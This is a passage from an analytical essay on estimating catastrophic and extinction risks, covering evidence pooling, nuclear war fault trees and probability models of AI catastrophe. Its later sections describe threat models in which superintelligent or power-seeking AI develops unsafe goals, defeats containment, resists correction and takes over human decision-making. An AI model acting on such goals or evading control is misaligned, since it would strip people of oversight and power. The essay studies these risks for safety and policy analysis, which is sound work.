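A simple Bayesian calculation treats both numbers as imperfect measurements of what the expert would believe after enough thought. It averages the logarithms of their odds, giving each a weight of 1/σ², where σ is its typical error on that scale. If the direct estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten and the calculated one by a factor of three, the calculated estimate gets 81% of the weight and the merged risk is 0.31%. Someone has to guess the size of the two errors. The method also assumes the errors are unrelated, so it won't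 correct for an expert whose general pessimism makes both numbers too high.

It is better to find out first why the numbers differ. A network covers only the routes in its diagram, while a direct estimate should cover every route. In this example, the gap implies a 1.8% risk from routes the network leaves out, which is 90% of the total risk. If the expert doesn't believe that, one of the numbers has to change.

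The analyst can also work backwards from an expert's overall estimate. The sunlight network gave a risk of 0.034%. If an expert accepts the diagram but insists the risk is 0.1%, the chance of extinction in the network's worst row would have to rise from 2% to 6.4%, with everything else unchanged. The expert can then consider whether 6.4% is believable, which is easier than judging 0.1% directly.

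Splitting a question and calculating the answer from its parts does not always give a better estimate. In the experiment on causes of death, splitting the question raised the students' estimates for both natural and unnatural deaths, so it helped only where the direct estimate had been too low.

When the parts are multiplied, it also matters how many there are. If the errors in n factors are unrelated and each factor is typically wrong by a factor of three, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 3^√n:

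| Number of factors | Unrelated errors | Errors all in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 27 |
| 5 | 11.7 | 243 |

If a direct estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten, multiplying three estimated factors gives a smaller error, and multiplying five gives a slightly larger one. If one person estimates all the factors and errs in the same direction each time, even three give a larger error than the direct estimate. Breaking a question into parts therefore helps most when people know much more about the parts than about the whole, and when different people judge different parts.

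### Counting the same evidence twice

Averaging can give the wrong answer when experts have separate evidence. In another example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts start at 50%, find different evidence and both move to 25%. Each finding divides the odds by three, so together they divide the odds by nine. The right answer is therefore 10%, lower than either expert's estimate. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) includes a formula for such cases, called multiplicative pooling. If both experts had instead moved to 25% because they read the same report, the right answer would be 25%.

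A panel that sees the results of several methods has to make the same distinction. Suppose its members start with a 1% probability of extinction, and a survey, a network and a set of scenarios each give them reason to triple the odds. If the three are independent, the odds rise 27-fold and the probability reaches 21%. If all three rest on the same specialists' opinions, the odds should only triple, which gives 2.9%. The panel could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation, because the three reports may present the same opinions in different forms, such as a chart or a story.

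The Global Challenges Foundation's figure for unknown risks is based on a 2008 survey, so a panel that saw both would be seeing the same survey twice. Beard and colleagues note that researchers often run surveys at conferences, where people can influence each other's answers before anyone writes them down.

Reports often share only part of their evidence. The panel should then count the factor from the shared evidence once and multiply it by the factor each report adds. If two reports each triple the odds, and a factor of 2 comes from data they share, each report adds a factor of 1.5. The combined factor is 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5, not 3 × 3 = 9, and the risk rises from 1% to 4.3%. Nobody can measure these factors precisely, but the organisers can at least give the panel a list of the people and data behind each result.

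Pennock and Wellman describe a general version of this approach. A decision-maker, real or imaginary, starts with a prior, treats every expert's answer as evidence and applies Bayes' rule. This is better founded than any average, but the decision-maker must judge how each expert's answer depends on the truth and on the other answers. That judgement may be harder than estimating the risk when, for example, ten experts have read each other's work for years.

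### Leaving some of the probability uncommitted

Two of the methods that Tonn and Stiefel compared make it easier to see which evidence an assessor used. For example, a whole-evidence Bayesian assessment, which judges each threat separately, might give a 0.2% risk of extinction from disease, 0.5% from machines and 0.3% from everything else, totalling 1%. If new evidence is twice as likely in a world heading for extinction by disease as in any other, Bayes' rule raises the disease figure to almost 0.4% and the total to 1.2%. A reviewer who disputes the evidence can change just that step.

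Evidential reasoning lets the assessor leave some probability uncommitted between survival and extinction. In an illustration from Beard and colleagues, evidence about how well humans adapt to environmental change supports a 30% probability that humanity will survive the next 1,000 years and a 10% probability that it won't. The other 60% stays uncommitted because the evidence doesn't favour either outcome, so the probability of extinction is somewhere between 10% and 70%.

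A combination function then adds further evidence. One well-known function, Dempster's rule, multiplies every pair of assignments, discards the pairs that contradict each other and rescales the rest. Suppose a second piece of evidence gives 20% to survival and 5% to extinction, and leaves 75% uncommitted:

| | Survival | Extinction | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First piece of evidence | 30% | 10% | 60% |
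| Second piece of evidence | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Combined | 42% | 11% | 47% |

The 11% comes from adding the pairs that support extinction, 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.11, and dividing by the 0.965 that remains after discarding contradictions. The range for extinction narrows to 11%–58%.

The rule also narrows the range if the assessor enters the same evidence twice. Combining the first row with itself reduces the uncommitted share from 60% to 38%, even though no new evidence has been added. When sources conflict sharply, discarding contradictions can produce nonsense. If one assessor gives disease a 99% probability of being the cause of an extinction and war 1%, and another gives machines 99% and war 1%, the combined probability of war is 100%.

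A range is better than a single estimate when the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure and the decision is the same across the range. A government that would fund a programme at any risk above 0.05% can act on "between 0.1% and 1%" without agreeing on a more exact figure. If the range were 0.01% to 1%, the government would have to choose a working figure or pay for more research, but it would know that its decision depended on the missing evidence. Ranking many programmes within a budget usually requires single estimates, because wide ranges overlap.

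A range can also overstate what is known. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, find that methods like evidential reasoning suit uncertainty that comes from incomplete knowledge. They treat ignorance as a separate condition, in which people don't know the relevant outcomes or mechanisms and so cannot give meaningful ranges. Part of the residual may be ignorance of this kind. A range from the lowest to the highest answer in a survey measures disagreement among the experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

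### Correcting for a flawed argument

A model's estimate also leaves out the chance that the model itself is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a correction. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The catastrophe happens either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

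By the definition of conditional probability, this equals

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report on the risk gives only P(X | A). The formula is a weighted arithmetic mean, which is the right average here because the argument is either sound or not.

In one example, a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and if it is unsound, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe still happens is about one in a billion, while the chance that the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. The corrected risk is the sum of the two, roughly a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been unsound.

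One in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure for P(not A). Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw may be in the theory, the model or the calculation. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York used an argument of about 30 steps to put the yearly risk of a disaster below 2 in a billion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

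P(X | not A) is harder to set. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, Ord and colleagues instead calculated how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine, the second term would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million, given the 6.5 billion people alive at the time. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was 1 in 10,000, P(X | not A) would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument.

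I think they make that assumption sound bolder than it is. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the danger may be as small as first estimated. Their own paper describes how Tegmark and Bostrom found, five years after the collider started running, that the Brookhaven analysis had ignored observation selection effects. Correcting for these effects gave an upper limit on the yearly risk of one in a trillion, which is lower than the original limit.

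P(X | not A) should therefore be what a well-informed person would believe without the argument. An analyst can estimate it with a cruder method, such as a historical limit, use a rival model, or ask experts for a direct estimate on the assumption that the original model is wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's argument about his laboratory is unsound, and that in this case the yearly risk is 0.01%, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for a pandemic. The second term is then one in a million per year, more than 30,000 times his figure of once in 33 billion years. The two risks are not for exactly the same event, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Even someone who is 99% sure that Fouchier is right should therefore put the risk far above his estimate.

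Additional arguments can reduce the second term. The safety case on black holes at CERN had three. Physicists expect such black holes to decay at once. If they didn't decay, they would probably carry an electric charge, and if charged black holes were dangerous, those produced by cosmic rays would already have done harm. If they were both stable and neutral, the survival of old, dense stars shows that they would consume the Earth too slowly to matter. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But arguments that depend on the same physics can fail together, so multiplying their chances of failure may count the same assurance several times.

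Ord and colleagues also apply the correction to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take such reports at face value, the remaining 10% raises an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

The correction matters much less for estimates of several percent, and it can lower them. If a model gives a risk of 20% but has a 30% chance of being unsound, and the analyst would estimate 2% if it were unsound, the corrected figure is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 2% = 14.6%.

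## Models of nuclear war and of superintelligence

Most of the calculations so far used invented numbers. Researchers have also built models of real dangers, mainly nuclear war and superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Models of nuclear war can draw on records of crises and false alarms, but models of superintelligence have no comparable records and rely almost entirely on argument and judgement.

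### False alarms in the United States and Russia

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated the yearly probability that the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. Their fault tree follows an alarm up the American chain of command:

1. A satellite or radar reports a possible attack, and officers check it.
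2. If a second kind of sensor seems to confirm the report, they call a conference to assess the threat.
3. If the evidence still looks strong, they brief the president.
4. The president decides whether to launch before the incoming missiles could disrupt a response.

They assume that Russia's procedure is similar. An alarm starts a war only if it passes every step, so AND gates join the steps. The alarm can be an ordinary false alarm or nuclear terrorism mistaken for an attack by the other country, and either can happen during calm or during a crisis. OR gates combine these routes.

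In a crisis, an alarm needs less confirmation, and an alarm that officers cannot explain in time counts as serious. If they have w minutes and explaining an alarm takes y minutes on average, the chance that it is still unexplained when time runs out is e^(−w/y). With an average of five minutes (an invented figure), officers would fail to explain 0.2% of alarms if they had half an hour and 37% if they had five minutes. A missile launched from the other country's territory allows up to half an hour, but one launched from a submarine near the coast may allow almost no time.

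The inputs vary a great deal in quality:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alarms | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–1983 |
| Second-stage alarms | None in four years, two in each of the other three | The same records |
| Chance of a crisis | Most likely 2% a year, at most 6% | One to three events in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
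| Nuclear terrorism | A wide range | A survey of security experts |
| Chance that a leader launches | A wide range | A uniform prior, updated on cases without a launch |

The last row has the weakest evidence. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response, in 1995, after Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket. With a uniform prior and n cases in which nobody launched, the average probability of a launch is 1/(n + 2), so a single case gives an average of 1/3, with a 90% range from 2.5% to 78%.

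They drew each input at random from its range, repeated this 10,000 times, and did the whole calculation under two assumptions about when leaders would believe a false alarm:

| Yearly probability of inadvertent war | At any time | Only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

A range of 0.001% to 7% would combine the bottom of one interval with the top of the other, so it is not the 90% interval under either assumption. If the yearly rate stayed constant, the chance of war over a century would range from 2% to near certainty under the first interval.

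The inputs that contributed most to this width were the time available for a decision, the number of second-stage alarms, whether a suspected missile comes from a submarine, and the chance that leaders launch. Uncertainty about terrorism made little difference because ordinary false alarms are much more common. The assumption about calm periods also matters. In this model the two countries spend on average only about half a day a year in crisis, but under the first assumption crises contribute about half of the mean risk, which makes a day of crisis several hundred times as dangerous as a calm day.

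### How far to trust the result

The uniform prior is as suspect here as it was for the exploding cargo ship. Oddly, it also makes the estimated risk depend little on the number of false alarms when none has reached the leader. Suppose a country has had 32 second-stage alarms in 37 years and none of them reached its leader. The average chance that the next one will is 1/34, and at 0.86 alarms a year this gives a 2.5% yearly chance of an alarm reaching the leader. If there had been only 16 alarms, the average would be 1/18 and the yearly chance would still be 2.4%, because fewer alarms also mean less evidence that officers handle them well. Barrett and colleagues found a milder form of this effect in the full model. The effect makes sense as a statement about what we know, but it would be a mistake to conclude that better sensors would hardly reduce the danger.

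The model has other, more obvious weaknesses. The alarm records were thirty years old when it appeared, and the frequency of crises comes mostly from the Cold War. Apart from stated conditions, the inputs vary independently, and terrorists in the model do not choose to strike during a crisis. Barrett and colleagues accept that some inputs are probably too high, but reply that the model also leaves out many ways for the system to fail, which could make the total too low. They ask readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values.

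They also checked the result against history. Their period of 37 years without an inadvertent war rules out yearly rates above 8% with 95% confidence, and their means are well below that. The test is lenient because it allows a rate of 7% a year, at which 37 years without such a war would have only a 7% chance. At 0.02% a year, the chance would be 99%. Weighting the results by how well they predict those 37 years would therefore lower the top of the interval, but the full adjustment would be too large because the estimates of how officers and leaders behave already reflect some of the same history.

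Comparisons between precautions are more reliable than the estimate of total risk. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If each secretly kept its forces off alert half the time, it would fall to 0.5%. An error in the chance that leaders launch would change all these figures by roughly the same proportion, so their ranking would change little. Under the second measure, however, a country that learned to detect when the other was off alert might be tempted to strike first.

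### Fourteen routes to nuclear war

Inadvertent war is only part of the risk. Baum (2018), in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, reviewed earlier models and found that nearly all covered only particular routes to nuclear war. Martin Hellman's model, for example, covers crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He took a rate of 0.06 threatening events a year from the historical record, with a third of them becoming crises. He then guessed a 10% to 50% chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for the chance that this use leads to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance per year of full-scale war by this route.

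Marsh calculated in 1985 that two sensors would both give a false alarm within the 27-minute flight of a land-based missile only once in about 20,000 years. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the alarms are independent, but a single rocket that looks like a missile could set off both sensors.

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, tried to cover every route. They distinguish 14 scenarios in two groups. In six, a country knows it is not under nuclear attack and strikes first, after a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis has escalated, intentionally or not. In the other eight, it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun. Four of these start with a real explosion, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, and four with a false alarm, such as a military exercise or a faulty computer chip. The yearly rate of nuclear war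 is

λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F,

where λ_T is the yearly rate of threats that could provoke a first strike, P_T the chance that such a threat does so, λ_F the yearly rate of mistaken beliefs in an attack, and P_F the chance that such a belief leads to a launch.

The formula can help decide whether to keep missiles on high alert. High alert may deter attackers, which lowers P_T, but it makes a mistaken launch easier, which raises P_F. In an invented example, threats occur 0.05 times a year and lead to war 2% of the time (P_T), while mistaken beliefs occur 0.5 times a year and lead to war 0.1% of the time (P_F), for a total rate of 0.15% a year. Taking missiles off high alert cuts P_F to 0.02%. The total then falls to 0.135% if P_T rises to 2.5%, but increases to 0.16% if P_T rises to 3%. The right policy therefore depends on a half-point difference in P_T, which nobody has measured.

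Baum and colleagues give no overall probability of nuclear war for the real world. The one nuclear war in 72 years is weak evidence for a rate of 1 in 72 a year, because that war began before nuclear weapons existed and ended with only one country possessing them. They instead compiled 60 incidents, made up of the Second World War and 59 others that might have become nuclear wars. Getting a rate from these requires judging how close each one came to nuclear war. If the average chance of nuclear war in the 59 near misses was 1%, the rate was about 0.8% a year, while averages of 0.1% and 10% give 0.08% and 8%. Historians disagree this much. Some think several incidents came very close, while Bruno Tertrais argues that none has since 1945.

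The list is also uneven. Baum and colleagues expect that they found a larger share of the incidents involving conventional war or the United States than of those involving terrorism. Some incidents fit several scenarios, and the Cuban crisis contained several ways for a war to start. They were probably right to leave out the total, since readers would have remembered the number without the guesswork behind it. The scenarios are useful even without a total, because they call for different precautions. For example, better training reduces human error at a warning station but doesn't stop an exercise from looking like preparation for an attack.

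### From nuclear war to extinction

Both nuclear models estimate only the probability that a war begins. The risk of extinction also depends on the size of the war and the chance that nobody survives a war of that size.

*A Model For The Impacts Of Nuclear War* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) maps the consequences that the third factor depends on. The model has branches for heat, blast, radiation, electromagnetic pulses and human reactions, all of which use a set of shared modules. The module for blocked sunlight leads to the one for agriculture, which leads to food shortages and then to infectious disease and the loss of law and order. This chain resembles the invented sunlight network, but the model has far more variables and no probabilities. According to Baum, the part linking the two models, which would describe how many weapons hit which targets, was still unfinished, and neither model had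 been quantified.

Existing studies don't provide the missing number either. Ecologists wrote in 1983 that human extinction after a nuclear war seemed unlikely but could not be ruled out. In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock judged that it would not happen, because people in Australia and New Zealand would have a better chance of surviving. Both conclusions came from studies of the environment, which are a poor basis for predicting what survivors would do. Baum (2015), in *The Risk of Nuclear Winter*, says nobody knows how severe the human consequences would be.

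One can work backwards from forecasts to see what the missing step would have to be. In the 2022 tournament, the median chance of extinction caused by nuclear war by 2100 was 0.074% among superforecasters and 0.55% among experts. Dividing these by the chance of at least one inadvertent war in the same 78 years gives the chance of extinction per war period:

| Yearly rate of inadvertent war | Chance of war by 2100 | Implied chance of extinction: superforecasters | Implied chance of extinction: experts |
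|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1.5% | 5% | 36% |
| 0.9% | 51% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| 7% | 99.7% | 0.07% | 0.55% |

These are upper limits, because the forecasters also considered deliberate wars. An expert who accepted the lowest rate and thought that nearly all nuclear wars would start by mistake would have to put the chance that such a war kills everyone at about one in three. Few people who have studied the consequences of nuclear war would defend that figure, so the expert would have to change one of the numbers.

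### A fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applies the same method to superintelligent AI, which does not exist. Its structure comes from published arguments about AI that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself. In the model, a catastrophe requires that such an AI arises, that its goals are unsafe, and that attempts to contain it fail. The paper does not estimate the probability of catastrophe.

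As Jackson and colleagues explain, a fault tree identifies minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event. Preventing any one failure in a set stops that combination from causing the event.

In 2017 Baum, Barrett and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used a version of the tree to study a published disagreement between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They traced it to three questions: whether people can evaluate an AI's values, whether people can give it good values, and whether it could develop good values by itself.

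An example with invented numbers shows why it helps to separate the last two. Suppose two experts both think there is an 80% chance that people fail to give a superintelligence good values. The first thinks there is a 90% chance that it would then fail to develop them by itself, and the second thinks the chance is 20%. It ends up with bad values only if both failures occur, so the first expert estimates a 72% chance of bad values and the second 16%. Research on how programmers could specify values would not settle this dispute, because the experts already agree on how likely people are to fail at that.

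The modellers had to infer each man's position from his writings and then fit it into a tree drawn by other people, so Goertzel might reject the branches as well as the numbers. The exercise is more convincing as a way to find questions for the two sides than as a measurement of what they believe. Showing them the tree and letting them change it would fix this.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did put numbers on his own argument, in a report that he first circulated in 2021. He asked whether AI systems that seek power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and divided the question into six premises. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

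| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans strategically | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to make such systems safe than to make unsafe ones that people still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
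| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest increases in the probabilities of several premises can produce a change of that size. For example, raising the first and fourth premises to 75%, the second to 92%, and the third and fifth to 46% is enough to reach 10%.

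Neither figure estimates extinction risk, because humanity could lose power permanently and survive. Estimating that risk would require a seventh factor. The 65% for the first premise is also a judgement from 2021 rather than a current estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task was 2032. Someone who raised the first premise to 95% because of this forecast and kept the other probabilities the same would get 7.5%.

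Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave total risk estimates ranging from below 0.001% to above 75%. In 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, whose answers implied a lower risk than Carlsmith's. Using the same premises did not bring people's totals closer together, but it does let a reader see which premises they disagree about.

### Whether long chains give low answers

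Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought the structure of the argument pushed the estimate down. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, in which an author lists many steps toward an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a small number.

Part of the objection is that people forget to assume the earlier steps are true when they estimate the later ones. Suppose there is an even chance that AI safety is a hard problem. If it is hard, three premises each have an 80% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 45% chance overall, and multiplying these gives 9%. The right answer is the average of 0.8³ and 0.1³, or 26%. If the first premise is true, the problem is probably hard, so the second should get 72%. If both are true,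 the third should get 79%. Carlsmith's probabilities are explicitly conditional, but it is difficult to judge a fourth premise as one would if three alarming ones had already come true.

People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. An author who splits a near-certain step in two, and allows some doubt about each half, lowers the overall probability without any new evidence. This is the reverse of the unpacking effect, in which listing alternative causes separately raises the total. The third part of the objection is that a chain describes only one route to a catastrophe. The probability of any other route has to be added.

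In defence of the method, multiplying the probabilities is correct if each is conditional on the earlier steps, and someone who thinks every step is nearly certain will get a high result. The method can also be used to estimate the chance of survival. If survival requires four things to go right, each with a 70% chance, then the probability of survival is 24% and that of disaster is 76%. An author who gets a low risk from a chain of failures and a high one from a chain of successes has made inconsistent estimates, and needs to work out which steps are responsible.

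The objection therefore justifies checking a chain of premises but not discarding it. An analyst can merge neighbouring premises and reestimate the shorter chain, ask other people for a direct estimate before showing them the premises, and list the routes to the outcome that the chain leaves out. The objection doesn't show that Carlsmith's original 5% was too low. His later increase is consistent with it, but could equally reflect what he had learned about AI in the meantime.

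### MTAIR

A chain cannot show how the answer to one question affects several others. MTAIR, the project behind the hand-built models mentioned earlier, tried to map these connections for the whole debate about advanced AI. David Manheim, who had interviewed the disease specialists, was one of its leaders. The team started from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 diagram of the main hypotheses in AI safety, published its own version in parts from 2021, and issued a summary report in 2022.

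The map begins with analogies and general beliefs about AI. These affect a section on how people might build machines of human-level ability, which leads to one on how quickly such machines would improve. Further sections cover whether AI systems might develop goals their makers did not intend, what safety research could achieve, and how people might lose control. A belief about the speed of improvement affects the final outcome by several paths, for example by changing the time available for safety research.

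The team built a first version in Analytica, the software that Barrett and colleagues had used for nuclear war. They planned to ask experts for the probabilities, which would have combined all three methods in one project. The 2022 report described the hypotheses, their connections and the software, but gave no estimate of the total risk based on experts' answers.

The map's size made it hard to finish. Many of its questions are abstract, few people can answer more than a handful, and each node needs a row filled in for every combination of its parents' values. A smaller map would have been easier, but would have left out some of the connections the team wanted to study. AMTAIR was a later attempt to automate the extraction.

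### Four factors without elicited values

Growiec and Prettner, two economists who first published their paper in 2025 and revised it in April 2026, went in the opposite direction and used only four factors:

- p₁ is the probability that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives within a stated period.
- p₂ is the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions.
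- p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start.
- p₄ is the probability that goals which were good at first cannot be corrected when circumstances change.

Catastrophe follows from a takeover with bad goals, or from one with good goals that cannot be corrected, so its probability is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄.

This is an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and follows what may happen next. Its second term adds another route, which partly addresses the objection to chains. But the tree leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, so Growiec and Prettner say the full risk from AI is greater. It also treats catastrophe as certain after a takeover by AI with bad goals, whereas Carlsmith has two further premises at that step. Growiec and Prettner's "doom" includes permanent loss of power as well as extinction, so their result is again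 for the wider of the two risks. They also wrongly cite Ord's one in six as a probability of extinction.

They found no expert estimates of the four factors. Carlsmith's reviewers had answered similar questions, but not these. Growiec and Prettner instead chose illustrative values that match well-known people's published totals, and they warn readers not to attribute the values to those people. The warning matters, because very different values give the same total. Their row for the superforecasters' 0.38% is the first one here, and the other two are invented alternatives:

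| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technology probably won't arrive | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% |
| It arrives, but people stay in charge | 100% | 2% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% |
| It may well take over, but with good goals | 95% | 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.38% |

If the technology arrives, a forecaster who holds the first view should change their estimate a great deal, while one who holds the second should not change it at all. A total of 0.38% is consistent with either view, so it is worth asking forecasters for the parts even when the total is known.

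In another of their rows, called "radically agnostic", every factor is 50% and the result is 19%. Like the uniform priors for the cargo ship, these values are not neutral about the outcome, because the result depends on how the factors are divided. If the arrival of the technology had been split into two steps at 50% each, the result would have been 9%.

The paper uses these probabilities to study how much society should pay to avoid a catastrophe, and concludes that it should pay a lot even if the risk is low. That conclusion doesn't depend on the illustrative values being right, but other decisions need more than illustrative values. According to Jackson and colleagues, analyses of catastrophic risk from AI are hard to use directly for choosing between safeguards or setting limits on acceptable risk. For nuclear war, Baum thinks the main obstacle is that decision-makers use risk analysis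 so little, and he urges researchers to work on reaching them.

### Whether anyone has now built a network for extinction

In 2020 Beard and colleagues wrote that nobody had applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk. By then there were fault trees for nuclear war and superintelligence, and an analyst could have converted either into a Bayesian network. However, the nuclear tree ended with the outbreak of war, and the superintelligence tree had no probabilities.

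The statement no longer holds, because the conditional trees of 2024 are simplified Bayesian networks about human extinction caused by AI. Seven superforecasters supplied every probability for one of these trees. AMTAIR also builds networks about existential risk, but it takes the probabilities from a text rather than a panel. Models of cyber and biological misuse have gone further in combining networks with elicitation, but they cover narrower harms.

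These exceptions are modest. The panel had only seven people, and the warning signs in their tree are events that would change a forecast but may not cause extinction. None of the models described here combines a causal network, a full set of probability tables elicited from experts, and human extinction as an outcome, even for a single danger.

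## Models of AI misuse that join all three methods

Models of AI misuse come closer to combining all three methods. Researchers start from scenarios, turn them into Bayesian networks and fill in the networks with experts' estimates. The harm they model is far less severe than extinction, usually money lost to cybercrime, so none of the results is an estimate of extinction risk. The models are still relevant because researchers have completed the whole procedure, and anyone who tries it for extinction will face the same choices with less data.

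### From a scenario to a yearly loss

The most complete example comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing the risks of AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out its method in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the range of possible attacks.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the factors for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
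4. Choose a measure of AI ability to go with each factor.
5. Ask experts, using the IDEA protocol, how each factor would change as AI improves on that measure.
6. Join the answers in a Bayesian network and sample from it.

For misuse there are four main factors, and multiplying them gives the expected harm per year:

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

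Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and a million dollars of damage per success. The expected harm is 100 million dollars a year. If AI raises all four numbers by 20%, the expected harm rises to about 207 million dollars (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). An analyst who counted only the higher success rate would estimate 120 million dollars and miss most of the increase.

The modeller then breaks the chance of success into a probability for each step of the attack. Small steps are easier to judge and show where a defence would help most. However, if the modeller lists particular ways of getting in, the estimate leaves out any others, which an expert judging the whole step could still consider. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for the same small step, so multiplying their answers may give a probability that does not describe any real attack. Murray and colleagues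 therefore keep a step whole if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers carry it out.

The baseline comes from incident records, case studies and other statistics, and at least one specialist reviews each model. To test this review, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, and sent it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is some evidence that reviewers catch gross errors, but the test involved only one reviewer, and specialists who receive a finished model may still accept numbers they would not have chosen.

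The fourth and fifth steps use benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for measuring what an AI system can do. The researchers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, experts suppose that it is the hardest one an AI can reliably solve, then estimate each factor for attackers who have full use of that AI. An analyst can then test a new AI system on the benchmark and use the results to get an estimate without consulting the experts again. SaferAI had tried the idea on a small scale earlier in 2025, in *Mapping AI benchmark data to quantitative risk estimates through expert elicitation*. That study linked one benchmark, a set of security exercises called Cybench, to only one factor, so it could not show how changes in several factors combine.

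In the last step, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. Each draw uses only one expert's values, so the method averages the experts' final answers rather than their separate inputs. This avoids the error of merging their estimates too early. However, the computer draws each factor independently, even when an expert thinks the factors are linked. Suppose an expert thinks AI is equally likely to triple both the number of attackers and their success rate or to change neither. The harm should then rise by a factor of 5 on average, the mean of 9 and 1. Independent draws give only 4, because each factor doubles on average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this kind of link, although easier attacks would presumably attract more attackers.

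As another shortcut, experts judge each step in the network assuming that the previous one succeeded, without being told about any earlier steps. This is enough if nobody can reach a step without passing all the earlier ones. Otherwise, the estimate leaves out some of the dependence between steps. In the earlier example of three premises that are all likely if AI safety is hard, the shortcut would give 23% instead of the correct 26%.

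### Nine scenarios and nine experts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers invited 43 security specialists, and the nine who accepted worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. That scenario has ten factors at five levels of AI ability, so each person had to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a discussion led by superforecasters. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented experts. One human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

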